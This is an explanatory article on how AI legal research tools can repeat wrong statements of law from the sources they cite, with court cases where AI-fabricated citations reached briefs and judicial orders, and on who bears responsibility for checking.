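# Checking AI legal answers when the sources they cite are wrong

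## What it means for a legal source to be wrong

AI legal research tools answer questions asked in ordinary language by searching a collection of court opinions, statutes and commentary and citing what they find. Lawyers use them to prepare advice and court filings. Self-represented litigants, who go to court without a lawyer, may have little else to rely on. AI became notorious in the courts for fabricated citations, which are references to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, lawyers cited cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge sanctioned them in 2023. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem".

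An AI tool can quote a real document word for word and still give a wrong answer because the document itself misstates the law. Checking the citation and quotation won't reveal this problem, which is called a source error. Some source errors are simple mistakes, but others are the law until a court with enough authority changes it. Telling them apart requires some background on how courts treat one another's decisions.

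### Authority, holdings and overruling

Lawyers support a statement of law by citing an authority, a legal source such as a statute or court opinion. A court must follow a binding authority even if the judge thinks it is mistaken. The judge may consider a persuasive authority but is free to reject it. The same opinion can be binding in one court and persuasive in another, depending on each court's relationship to the court that issued it.

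*Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025) describes the hierarchy of American federal courts. The 94 district courts, at the bottom, hold trials. Twelve regional courts of appeals oversee them (a thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears specialised appeals such as patent cases), and the Supreme Court is at the top. A district court's decision binds no other court. A court of appeals binds only the district courts in its own region, so a district judge in North Carolina must follow a Fourth Circuit opinion, while a district judge in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit, may disagree with it. Each state has a separate hierarchy with its own highest court.

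Only part of a binding opinion binds later courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical opinion recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it, and announces who won. The ruling that the court needed to decide the case is the holding. Other remarks are dicta, which later courts need not follow. Whether an opinion is published also matters. Georgetown Law (2018) warns its students that in most federal circuits an "unpublished" opinion is only persuasive, even when it comes from a court of appeals.

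Judges seldom label their own holdings, so later readers have to work them out. The encyclopedia's example is a case in which a manufacturer was liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The holding could be read to cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if carelessly made. Two careful lawyers can describe that holding differently without either of them misreporting the case, but they can't both be right if they disagree about whether a court granted or denied a motion.

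A court overrules a decision when it removes the decision's binding force because it now considers it wrong. A court can overrule its own past decisions and those of lower courts, but not those of a higher court. The overruled opinion stays in the databases unchanged, so lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later cases have treated an authority. The best-known American citators are LexisNexis's Shepard's and KeyCite, which is part of Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A red flag on KeyCite means that at least one point of law in the case is no longer good, though the rest of the case may be sound.

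### Source, retrieval and generation

The main commercial tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe its two steps in *Hallucination-Free?*. The system first searches its collection for documents that seem relevant, often by comparing the question's meaning with that of stored passages. It then gives the question and the retrieved text to a language model, which writes the answer. Like a student in an open-book exam, the model no longer has to rely on memory, but it does have to rely on the text it is given.

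An answer can therefore go wrong in three places, and Magesh and colleagues' 2024 tests of commercial products include an example of each.

A retrieval error occurs when the search returns a source that does not fit the question, or misses the one that governs it. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in certain criminal prosecutions, the tool relied on a source that defined moral *turpitude*, a similar phrase with an unrelated legal meaning.

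A generation error occurs when the model invents something or misreports its sources. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the things they made in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited contained those words, but the judge was describing what the defendant company had announced. The answer was therefore misgrounded, meaning that it cited a real source that does not support the claim.

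A source error can make an answer wrong even when the search and the model both work correctly. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real, no court had overturned it, and it carried a positive Shepard's symbol. But the tool relied on its description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. This could fairly be called a retrieval error too, since the search should have found the overruling decision. The categories overlap here, and an answer can contain more than one error.

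The distinction still earns its place, because the usual ways of measuring RAG systems skip source errors altogether. Magesh and colleagues point out that evaluations of general-purpose systems often assume every retrievable document to be true, authoritative and applicable. The assumption is built into a common metric that Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, describe. An evaluator lists the claims in an answer, checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and computes

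$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Nothing in the fraction refers to the law. A tool that copies a false sentence exactly gets full marks for it.

### A judge misreports another case

Judges routinely describe earlier cases, and sometimes they get one wrong. They attribute a holding to a court that held the opposite, or quote words that the earlier opinion does not contain. Such errors appear in genuine opinions issued under a court's name, including some from American federal courts.

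The court that issued the opinion can correct it. For civil cases in federal district courts, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 60. Relief from a Judgment or Order* lets the court fix a clerical mistake, or one arising from oversight or omission, in a judgment, an order or another part of the record. The court can do this at a party's request or on its own. While an appeal is pending, it needs the appeals court's permission.

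It is not entirely clear how far a court's power to correct its own opinions extends. A wrong docket number is a clerical error. If the judge misread an earlier case and then reasoned from the misreading, the error is hard to call clerical, and the losing party would more naturally ask for reconsideration or appeal. A party who won for other reasons has little cause to do either. Outsiders who notice the error, including the publisher of a legal database, can point it out but cannot change the opinion.

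### The law has changed since

Many legal sources that are now wrong were right when they were published. Later, a court overruled the decision, a legislature amended the statute, or an agency withdrew its guidance. These actions change the law without correcting the old document, which becomes a record of what the law used to be.

That body need not be a court. In *Graham County Soil & Water Conservation District v. United States ex rel. Wilson* (2005), the Supreme Court dealt with an ambiguous time limit for suits by workers who suffer retaliation under the False Claims Act. Congress then amended the statute to make the limit clear. The opinion did not have to be overruled to become a poor guide to the deadline. (Magesh and colleagues put a question about this time limit to Lexis+ AI, which, to its credit, cited the updated section.)

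It can be hard to establish whether a court has overruled a decision. The US government's list, GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), warns that some overrulings are express while readers must deduce others from related cases, so opinions will differ on what belongs in the list. Courts also get this wrong. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court once concluded that later US Supreme Court decisions had implicitly overruled a 1917 precedent, *Pennsylvania Fire*. In *Mallory*, the US Supreme Court set that judgment aside and held that the state court should not have declined to follow the precedent on that ground (Faegre Drinker, 2023). A research tool that reported the 1917 case as binding would have been correct even though a state's highest court had concluded otherwise.

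Some sources are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, studies precedents that the Supreme Court gradually weakens or ignores without overruling them. For a time, *Chevron*, the case that told judges to defer to agencies' readings of statutes, was one of these. Labeling such a case "good law" is correct but leaves out most of what a lawyer would want to know.

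Preferring the newest document does not solve the problem either. Ishihara and colleagues, who are designing a system for medical lawsuits in Japan, note that a judge must assess a doctor's negligence by the law and medical knowledge on the day of treatment, but must assess whether the treatment caused the harm by the best knowledge available when the hearings close. One lawsuit can therefore need an old source for one issue and a new source for another, so whether a source is out of date depends on the date that applies to the issue.

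### The publisher's summary or flag is mistaken

Editors at Westlaw and Lexis write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case, and the databases print them above the opinion. Much of what a lawyer sees on the screen was therefore not written by a judge. Stanford's Robert Crown Law Library recommends headnotes for finding cases but tells students never to cite them.

The Supreme Court made the same point in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* describes how a lawyer in that case relied on the headnote, or summary, of an earlier case because it suited his client better than the decision itself. The Court's own reporter, the official who prepares its decisions for publication, had written the headnote. The Court replied that "the headnote is not the work of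 the court" and that this one misread the decision. It added that some states had statutes that gave headnotes a different standing.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. In August 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) sent an appeals court the Westlaw copy of a new Supreme Court ruling on research grants from the National Institutes of Health. Under "Holdings", the copy lists two points, both in the federal government's favour: the district court had no jurisdiction over claims about terminated grants, and the government faced irreparable harm. Massachusetts cited the ruling for a different point, that challenges to the agency's *guidance* belong in district court. The state's lawyers drew that conclusion from Justice Barrett's separate opinion and the votes of four colleagues who would have gone further. Both listed points are accurate, but a tool that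 retrieved only the list would miss the reason the state thought the case helped it.

Citator flags are also editorial judgments, and editors disagree. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) describes Paul Hellyer's study of 357 pairs of cases. In each pair, at least one of three citators had recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three agreed on negative treatment in only 53 pairs, about 15%. In June 2026, LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, found that Shepard's put some indicator on 98.7% of 1,000 cases, while KeyCite left 77.3% with no flag. That gap overstates the disagreement, because Shepard's also marks positive treatment, and LexisNexis found that the two services identify cases that are no longer good law at similar rates.

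The publisher, or the author of a treatise, can correct this kind of error and needs nobody's permission. The opinion underneath was never wrong.

### The court misread the law, and its decision binds anyway

Suppose a court of appeals reads a statute in a way that its words cannot support, and every specialist agrees that the court got it wrong. Precedents partly make the law, so the misreading becomes the rule, and district judges in that region must apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a particularly strong version of precedent, which common-law systems such as those of England and the United States chose to adopt. Under it, later courts must follow even a decision that was wrong under the law as it stood before.

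A wrong precedent can be undone by a higher court, by the same court if it overrules itself, or, where the dispute is about a statute, by the legislature. Lower courts may not disregard a precedent because they predict it will be overruled. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Supreme Court told the courts of appeals to follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have undermined its reasoning, and to leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. The Court does not overrule every decision it disagrees with. The Congressional Research Service lists factors the Court has weighed in constitutional cases, including whether lower courts can apply the rule in practice.

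"Source error" may not be the right name for a binding decision that misreads the law. A tool that reports the bad reading as the rule in that region gives a trial lawyer there the correct answer, and quietly substituting the better reading could lose the lawyer the case. The same answer is incomplete for a lawyer preparing an appeal, who needs to know that the rule can be challenged, and misleading for a lawyer in another region, where the decision is persuasive but not binding.

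If a court of appeals misdescribes an earlier case and bases its holding on that misdescription, the courts below it must follow the holding, so correcting the description no longer fixes the problem.

### An invented example: opinion B and case A

This example involves the simplest kind of source error. In case A, a tenant sued a landlord, and the landlord filed a motion to dismiss. Such a motion asks the court to end a lawsuit at the outset because the law gives the plaintiff no claim, even if everything in the complaint is true. The trial judge granted the motion and the court of appeals agreed, so tenants in that court's region have no claim of this type.

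Some years later, a trial judge in the same region writes opinion B, about a different lease. The judge mentions in passing: "In case A, the court denied the landlord's motion to dismiss a claim of this type." The word "denied" should be "granted", but nobody notices the error or appeals the decision.

A user asks a research tool whether such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. The tool retrieves opinion B, quotes the sentence exactly, and answers yes, because the court in case A let one proceed. A careful reader could check that answer in four ways.

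| Check | What the reader must open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | An index of cases | Pass |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Opinion B | Pass |
| Does the source support the claim? | Opinion B | Pass |
| Does the claim state the law? | Case A | Fail |

The faithfulness score is a perfect 1. A citator search on B would probably show no problem either, since no court has overruled it. The answer fails only the last check, which is the only one that requires the reader to consult a document the tool never retrieved.

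Small changes to the story would change where the error occurs. If the judge in B had correctly written "granted" and the model had changed it to "denied", that would be a generation error, and the third check would catch it. If the tool had instead fetched an accurate opinion from another state where tenants do have such a claim, that would be a retrieval error. The first three checks might all pass again, but the court's name on the first page would give a lawyer reason to stop. Opinion B has no such warning sign, because it comes from a judge in the right region and covers the right subject.

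### What is in dispute

People who agree on every fact in that example still disagree about whether the tool failed, because they define a reliable answer differently. The field's terms reflect this disagreement. Groundedness is the degree to which the cited sources support an answer's claims, but Magesh and colleagues observe that computer scientists call any answer grounded if it follows the documents supplied, whether or not it is accurate. Magesh and colleagues use the word only for answers that rest on the governing law. The answer from opinion B is therefore grounded in the computer scientists' sense but not in this stricter one.

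Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a stricter standard, legal warrant. A claim has warrant when the authority behind it exists, applies to the situation, is current, has the legal status the system gives it, and supports the claim. Even this standard doesn't settle the example. If opinion B counts as the authority for what happened in case A, all five conditions arguably hold. But if only case A can be the authority for its own outcome, the claim has no support.

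The other dispute is over who is responsible for the wrong statement once someone has relied on it. A lawyer who signs a court filing is answerable for its contents, and this one could have read case A. The judge who wrote opinion B made the mistake and is the only one of these parties who can correct it directly. The publisher distributed the opinion, and the AI company could have built a tool that follows B's citation to A before repeating B's description of it. If the user was a self-represented litigant, no lawyer was involved who could have read A.

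## How wrong statements of law get into opinions and databases

A real federal opinion contains the same mistake as the invented opinion B, which says a motion was denied when the court had granted it. Shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, had sued it for allegedly lying about one of its products, and CorMedix asked Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey to dismiss the suit. He refused on June 30, 2025, in an opinion that relied on earlier shareholder cases and misstated the outcomes of at least three of them in this way.

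### The CorMedix opinion

Much of the argument concerned scienter, which roughly means that a defendant meant to deceive or knew a statement was false. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, compared the opinion with the cases it cited and wrote to the judge about what he found. The table is based on ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

| Case | What Neals wrote about it | What the court had done |
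|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (2024) | The court applied the "core operations doctrine", which asks courts to assume that a company knows about issues with its core products | Rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed the complaint |
| *In re Intelligroup* (2007) | Executives made actionable misstatements by signing certifications while knowing of serious failures in internal controls | Dismissed the suit and declined to infer knowledge from the certifications |
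| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* | Access to internal emails and memos supported a finding of scienter | Granted the motion to dismiss, without discussing emails or memos |

Neals described the third decision as a 2021 decision from New York, though he may have meant a 2025 one from New Jersey. He also credited earlier decisions with sentences they do not contain, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive." He attributed two more quotations to the company's side, although nobody in the lawsuit had alleged that it made those statements.

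The legal news site Above the Law observed that none of the cases seemed to be fake, so someone who only looked up their names would have found little wrong.

Within about three weeks of the opinion's release, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it in their own case as persuasive authority. Lawyers at Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. Lichtman then wrote to Neals on July 22 to point out the mistakes, adding that CorMedix was not asking him to reconsider. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

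Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the judge filed a corrected version in late August and again declined to dismiss the case, so the errors did not change who won that round. If anything, that makes them harder to catch, because an appeals court reviews the result, and a judge can reach the same result with or without a false description of *Dang*. In this case, the losing side's large law firm read the authorities anyway.

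Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals what part AI had played. In an October letter sent through the federal courts' Administrative Office, Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both the judge's policy and the law school's prohibited using it. Drafts normally went through several rounds of review, including a check with citation software, but this early draft reached the docket, the court's public file of the case, before any of that review.

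Neals wrote that he took the opinion off the public docket so that nobody, including self-represented litigants, would think they could rely on it. The final opinion has a footnote explaining that the court inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and then withdrew it, but the footnote does not identify the false statements in the draft, which someone who had already copied one would need to know.

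### A correction that left a fake case in place

Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in southern Mississippi, issued an order with more obvious problems. He temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the errors that an appeals court later listed. Wingate named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and he cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist".

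He also misquoted the statute. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order put four phrases in quotation marks as things the law bans, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", but none of them is in the act. This may be the most dangerous part of the order for later research. Invented plaintiffs matter mainly to the people in the lawsuit, but a teacher who asked an AI tool what House Bill 1193 prohibits could have received a federal judge's misquotation as the answer.

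Two days later, Mississippi's lawyers told the court about these mistakes. It then removed the order from the docket and replaced it with a corrected version backdated to July 20. The state asked the court to restore the original as a superseded order, but the court refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". Federal procedure uses that word for mistakes a court may fix on its own, and it doesn't seem to fit words that the legislature never wrote.

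Wingate (2025) defended the word "clerical" in his own letter for Grassley, explaining that he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and the draft had gone onto the docket without its usual review. Wingate wrote that a second clerk would now check every draft and that staff would attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case.

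The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate's letter three months later does not mention it.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction Wingate had since issued and reassigned the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. The majority did not accept that the errors were only clerical. It objected to Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent as well as to the fabrications. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the governing law.

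Smith's panel could read the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have it. Grassley had pressed the judges to put the original orders back on their dockets, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, and Wingate refused. Neals and Wingate gave much the same reason for removing them, that people might cite a flawed order if it stayed up. That worry is fair, since lawyers had already cited the flawed CorMedix order. But copies survive in briefs and on other people's computers, and without the official version, readers have nothing to compare them with. Leaving the bad order up with a prominent notice across every page would seem to meet both concerns.

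### From a lawyer's brief into a judge's order

In New Jersey and Mississippi, the errors began with the judges' staff. A party's lawyer can also introduce errors, which a judge who trusts the brief then repeats.

That nearly happened in California in April 2025. Jacqueline Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, and her lawyers sent a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. Wilner had to decide whether State Farm could keep certain documents confidential. One of Lacey's lawyers, Trent Copeland, had used AI to prepare an outline. According to the ABA Journal, he later said that it relied partly on Google Gemini and two products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Copeland sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates. They did not know that AI had helped write it, and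 they copied its research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

In his 2025 sanctions order for the Central District of California, Wilner found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the authorities did not exist, and others were real cases with invented quotations. For example, the brief quoted a long sentence from *National Steel Products*, a 1985 California decision, that would have removed the privilege from most of an insurer's internal claim files. Wilner checked the decision on Westlaw and found that it did not contain the sentence.

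He emailed the lawyers about two citations that he could not confirm. They deleted those two, thanked him for catching them, and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Wilner wrote that the brief had left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" until he looked up the cases, and that he had come close to putting the false material in a judicial order. (He struck the briefs and made the two firms pay $31,100.)

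The fake cases also described the substantive rules fairly accurately. Wilner conceded in a footnote that they "weren't too far off the mark", but he did not accept this as an excuse. An invented case that stated an absurd rule would have made him suspicious sooner.

A trial judge in Georgia issued an order that relied on two cases that don't exist, and did not catch the problem. The order denied Nimat Shahid's request to reopen her divorce. Her husband had notified her of the case by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown, and she said he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the state's Court of Appeals vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

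American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side. According to the Court of Appeals, the order in Shahid's case "purports to have been prepared by" her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Lynch had cited the same two fake cases in an earlier filing. The court made no finding about how the fake cases got into the order, but they most likely came from a lawyer's draft. At least one Georgia judge now applies the same rules to proposed orders as to briefs (Emadi, 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*).

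Shahid might easily have lost her appeal. She needed the appeals court's permission to bring it, and the file contained no transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeals court ordinarily presumes that the trial court followed the law. Shahid overcame that presumption by showing that the two cases cited in the order did not exist. It's not clear that she could have done so if the order had misdescribed two real cases instead.

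Of the 15 case citations in Lynch's appeal brief, 11 were fake or irrelevant. She asked for attorney's fees, citing a *Johnson v. Johnson* that the court could not find. The supposed ruling contradicted Georgia law, which does not allow fees for an appeal under the statute she cited. The court fined her $2,500, the most it could.

An appendix to the opinion lists the fake cases by name, including a *Reynolds v. Reynolds*. Shahid had relied on a different, real *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, so the opinion refers to both. Software that processes thousands of opinions may confuse the two, though a careful reader can tell them apart.

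### How Westlaw and Lexis handled invented cases

Publishers often post an opinion before their editors have reviewed it. The Lexis copy of *Shahid* opened with a notice that the text was the first available from the court and that headnotes and Shepard's analysis would come later. Readers can therefore see whatever a judge attaches to an opinion before an editor has considered what it is.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers on June 22, 2023, he attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as Appendix A so that readers could see what they had submitted. He added a watermark that warned against citing it.

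*Varghese* looks like an Eleventh Circuit opinion, with a docket number and the names of three real judges. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Varghese* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes the story of Anish Varghese, who missed a flight to New York because the airline had overbooked it. The text breaks off without a conclusion.

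Castel also traced the citations. The one given for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339", means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. That page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. *Varghese* cites several more invented cases, and many of their citations also belong to real cases. The citation for the supposed *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, for example, leads to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.

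The lawyers who defended Mata's lawyers at the sanctions stage knew the cases were fake, but they still accidentally listed three of them among the authorities in their own brief. They then noticed the mistake and fixed it.

Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of *Varghese* along with Castel's opinion and turned the citations in it into live links. A law librarian who checked both services repeatedly that evening describes this in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within a few days both services had removed the text, added a disclaimer, and put *Varghese* back as an image, which people can read but cannot click through or easily copy from.

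It worked. By June 2026, courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one other court, the Fifth Circuit, had cited *Varghese*. It was disciplining a lawyer and used the case as an example of the danger.

By then both services had a routine for opinions that mention suspect citations. Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of the page, usually within a day or two of adding the case. The note describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and states that they "are not attributable to the Court". Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", next to a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it, such as an invented case or a false quotation or holding attributed to a real case.

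On June 5, 2026, Lexis had a warning on 889 opinions (673 federal) and Westlaw had one on 797 (645 federal). At least 92 opinions therefore had a warning on Lexis but not on Westlaw.

Both services try to leave fake citations unlinked, and both have sometimes failed. The UNC Law Library describes links from a fake case to the real case with the same citation. Castel found the same problem in *Varghese*. It could happen if software reads the volume and page number but ignores the case name. Lexis's new system is meant to quarantine suspect citations so that they don't link to anything.

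Publishers can add these warnings only after somebody has identified the fake. In *Mata*, the judge had spent pages explaining that *Varghese* was invented, so an editor only had to read the opinion. For the first three weeks after the CorMedix opinion was issued, an editor would have found nothing in it to show that its account of *Dang* was false. Westlaw's wording fits *Mata* much better than the Mississippi order, where the false citation to *Cousins* was the court's own. AI research tools retrieve passages, so a warning at the top of an opinion helps only if the publisher has built its tool to include that warning with a paragraph from the middle.

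### Errors older than AI

Legal publishers spread mistakes long before language models existed. The headnote in *Detroit Timber* misled one lawyer in 1906, but a headnote from twenty years earlier had much larger consequences.

*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) was a dispute about railroad taxes. Before the lawyers argued it, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Supreme Court did not want to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covers corporations, because the justices all thought it did. The Court then decided the case on a narrower point of tax law and said in its opinion that it did not need to decide the constitutional question. The Court's reporter nevertheless wrote a headnote that began by stating that corporations are persons under the amendment. Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v.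 Beckwith*, the Supreme Court cited *Santa Clara* as having held this.

Waite did make the remark, but the reporter presented a comment from the bench as a holding. Once the Court repeated the point in later decisions, it was law regardless of what *Santa Clara* had decided.

Statute books contain errors as well. In 1916, Congress passed a provision that let national banks in small towns sell insurance. From 1952, the compilers of the United States Code, the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject, left it out and stated in a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had never repealed it. The error came from misplaced quotation marks in the 1916 act. For this part of the Code, the text that Congress enacted prevails over the compilers'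 version, so the Code was wrong on this point for about forty years.

Judges and lawyers also copy one another. The Washington Times (2025) mentions the long-standing habit of pasting strings of citations from earlier opinions into new ones. Someone who does this may never read the cases, and would then repeat any error in the earlier judge's description of them. A language model that summarises an opinion without checking the cases it cites does much the same thing, but can do it for far more people at once.

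### How often it happens

Most of the available numbers come from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI fabrications. The database had nearly 250 cases in August 2025, according to the Washington Times. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports 1,600 cases from 35 countries by June 2026, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company's blog, gives the total as 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 American cases.

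That is almost nine times as many in fourteen months. Some of the growth must come from more people using AI in court. But the database is also crowd-sourced and much better known than it was, and judges may now be quicker to write about fabrications. Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the American cases, and lawyers for the rest.

Charlotin explains that these figures cover decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, typically fake citations, and that he does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. He makes an exception for some judges' decisions where AI use is alleged but unconfirmed. Nearly all entries concern a party's filing. A court that rejects a fake citation has usually kept it out of the law, so most entries record fake citations that never became errors in a legal source. The figures therefore don't measure how often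 legal sources are wrong.

In August 2025 only four of the nearly 250 cases counted involved errors in judges' own rulings. These were the New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia rulings and one from India. Charlotin had heard of others in Latin America but could not track them down. He told The Washington Times that the systemic damage is "immensely worse when a judge does it".

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court decision appeared to cite fictitious cases in the court's own reasons. Nobody has established whether AI was responsible, according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication.

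Four in 250 is the share of known AI incidents that involved judges, not the share of court opinions that misdescribe another case. There seems to be no published estimate of the second figure. The federal courts don't have one for filings either. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew of such incidents "anecdotally" and did not systematically track them nationally. To produce an estimate for opinions, someone would have to draw a random sample and check what each opinion says about the cases it cites against the cases themselves.

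The errors people have caught are also unlikely to be typical. Fabricated cases dominate the count partly because they are the easiest to detect, since a search for one finds nothing or finds a case with a different name. A search for a real case, such as *Dang v. Amarin*, finds it even when its outcome has been misstated, so a reader has to read the decision as far as the ruling to learn that the shareholders lost.

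## The view that the lawyer who signs must check the law

In the invented example, a lawyer who got the tool's answer could have opened case A and seen that the court granted the motion. On the first of the four views, this is enough to make the lawyer responsible. The mistake may have begun with a model, a search engine, an editor or a judge, but the lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents.

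There are good reasons to give this duty to the signing lawyer, who is trained to read opinions, can usually get hold of them, and risks losing a licence. The lawyer also knows what the answer is for, and so whether to cite a mistaken but binding decision or to challenge it. The duty is the same whatever went wrong, so nobody has to establish whether a false sentence was a source error, a retrieval error or a generation error before deciding who should have caught it.

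Sharing responsibility also lets each party blame another. When a client loses a case, the AI company can blame the publisher's database, and the publisher can blame the judge. If the lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check the law, the lawyer remains responsible even when everyone else has failed.

### What a signature certifies

In federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a signed paper certifies that its legal contentions are warranted by existing law, or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law or making new law. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

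The rule covers a brief's arguments as well as its citations, so a brief whose citations are all correct can still violate it if its argument has no basis in law. Sincerity isn't a defence either. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 said it wanted to rule out any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for a patently frivolous argument. But the lawyer promises a reasonable inquiry and does not guarantee that the brief describes the law correctly.

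Rule 11 also requires a party who wants sanctions to first serve the motion on the other side and give it 21 days to withdraw the offending paper. A judge who raises the problem without being asked does not have to offer that chance.

Lawyers also owe professional duties under state rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. These duties apply in criminal cases and appeals, where Rule 11 does not. The duty of competence requires the knowledge and preparation that the work needs. The duty of candor forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. They must also disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against their client if they know of it and the other side has missed it. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that junior lawyers and staff meet the same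 standards.

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but courts cite it. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, and should protect clients' confidential information. Before filing anything, they must review the AI's output and correct its errors, including misstatements of law and missing controlling authority.

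According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has had good experience with a product designed for legal work may need to verify less. That sounds sensible for sorting a thousand contracts, but later guidance is stricter about court filings. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, published by the New York State Bar Association, tells lawyers to treat AI output as unverified and to pull the primary source for every case they cite.

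### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case, and the judge applied a sentencing enhancement for his leading role. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, appealed the enhancement. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw.

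They then read the brief and found three quotations that did not appear in the sources it cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The court searched for the same or similar language in any relevant authority and found none, so the lawyer had not simply attached real quotations to the wrong cases.

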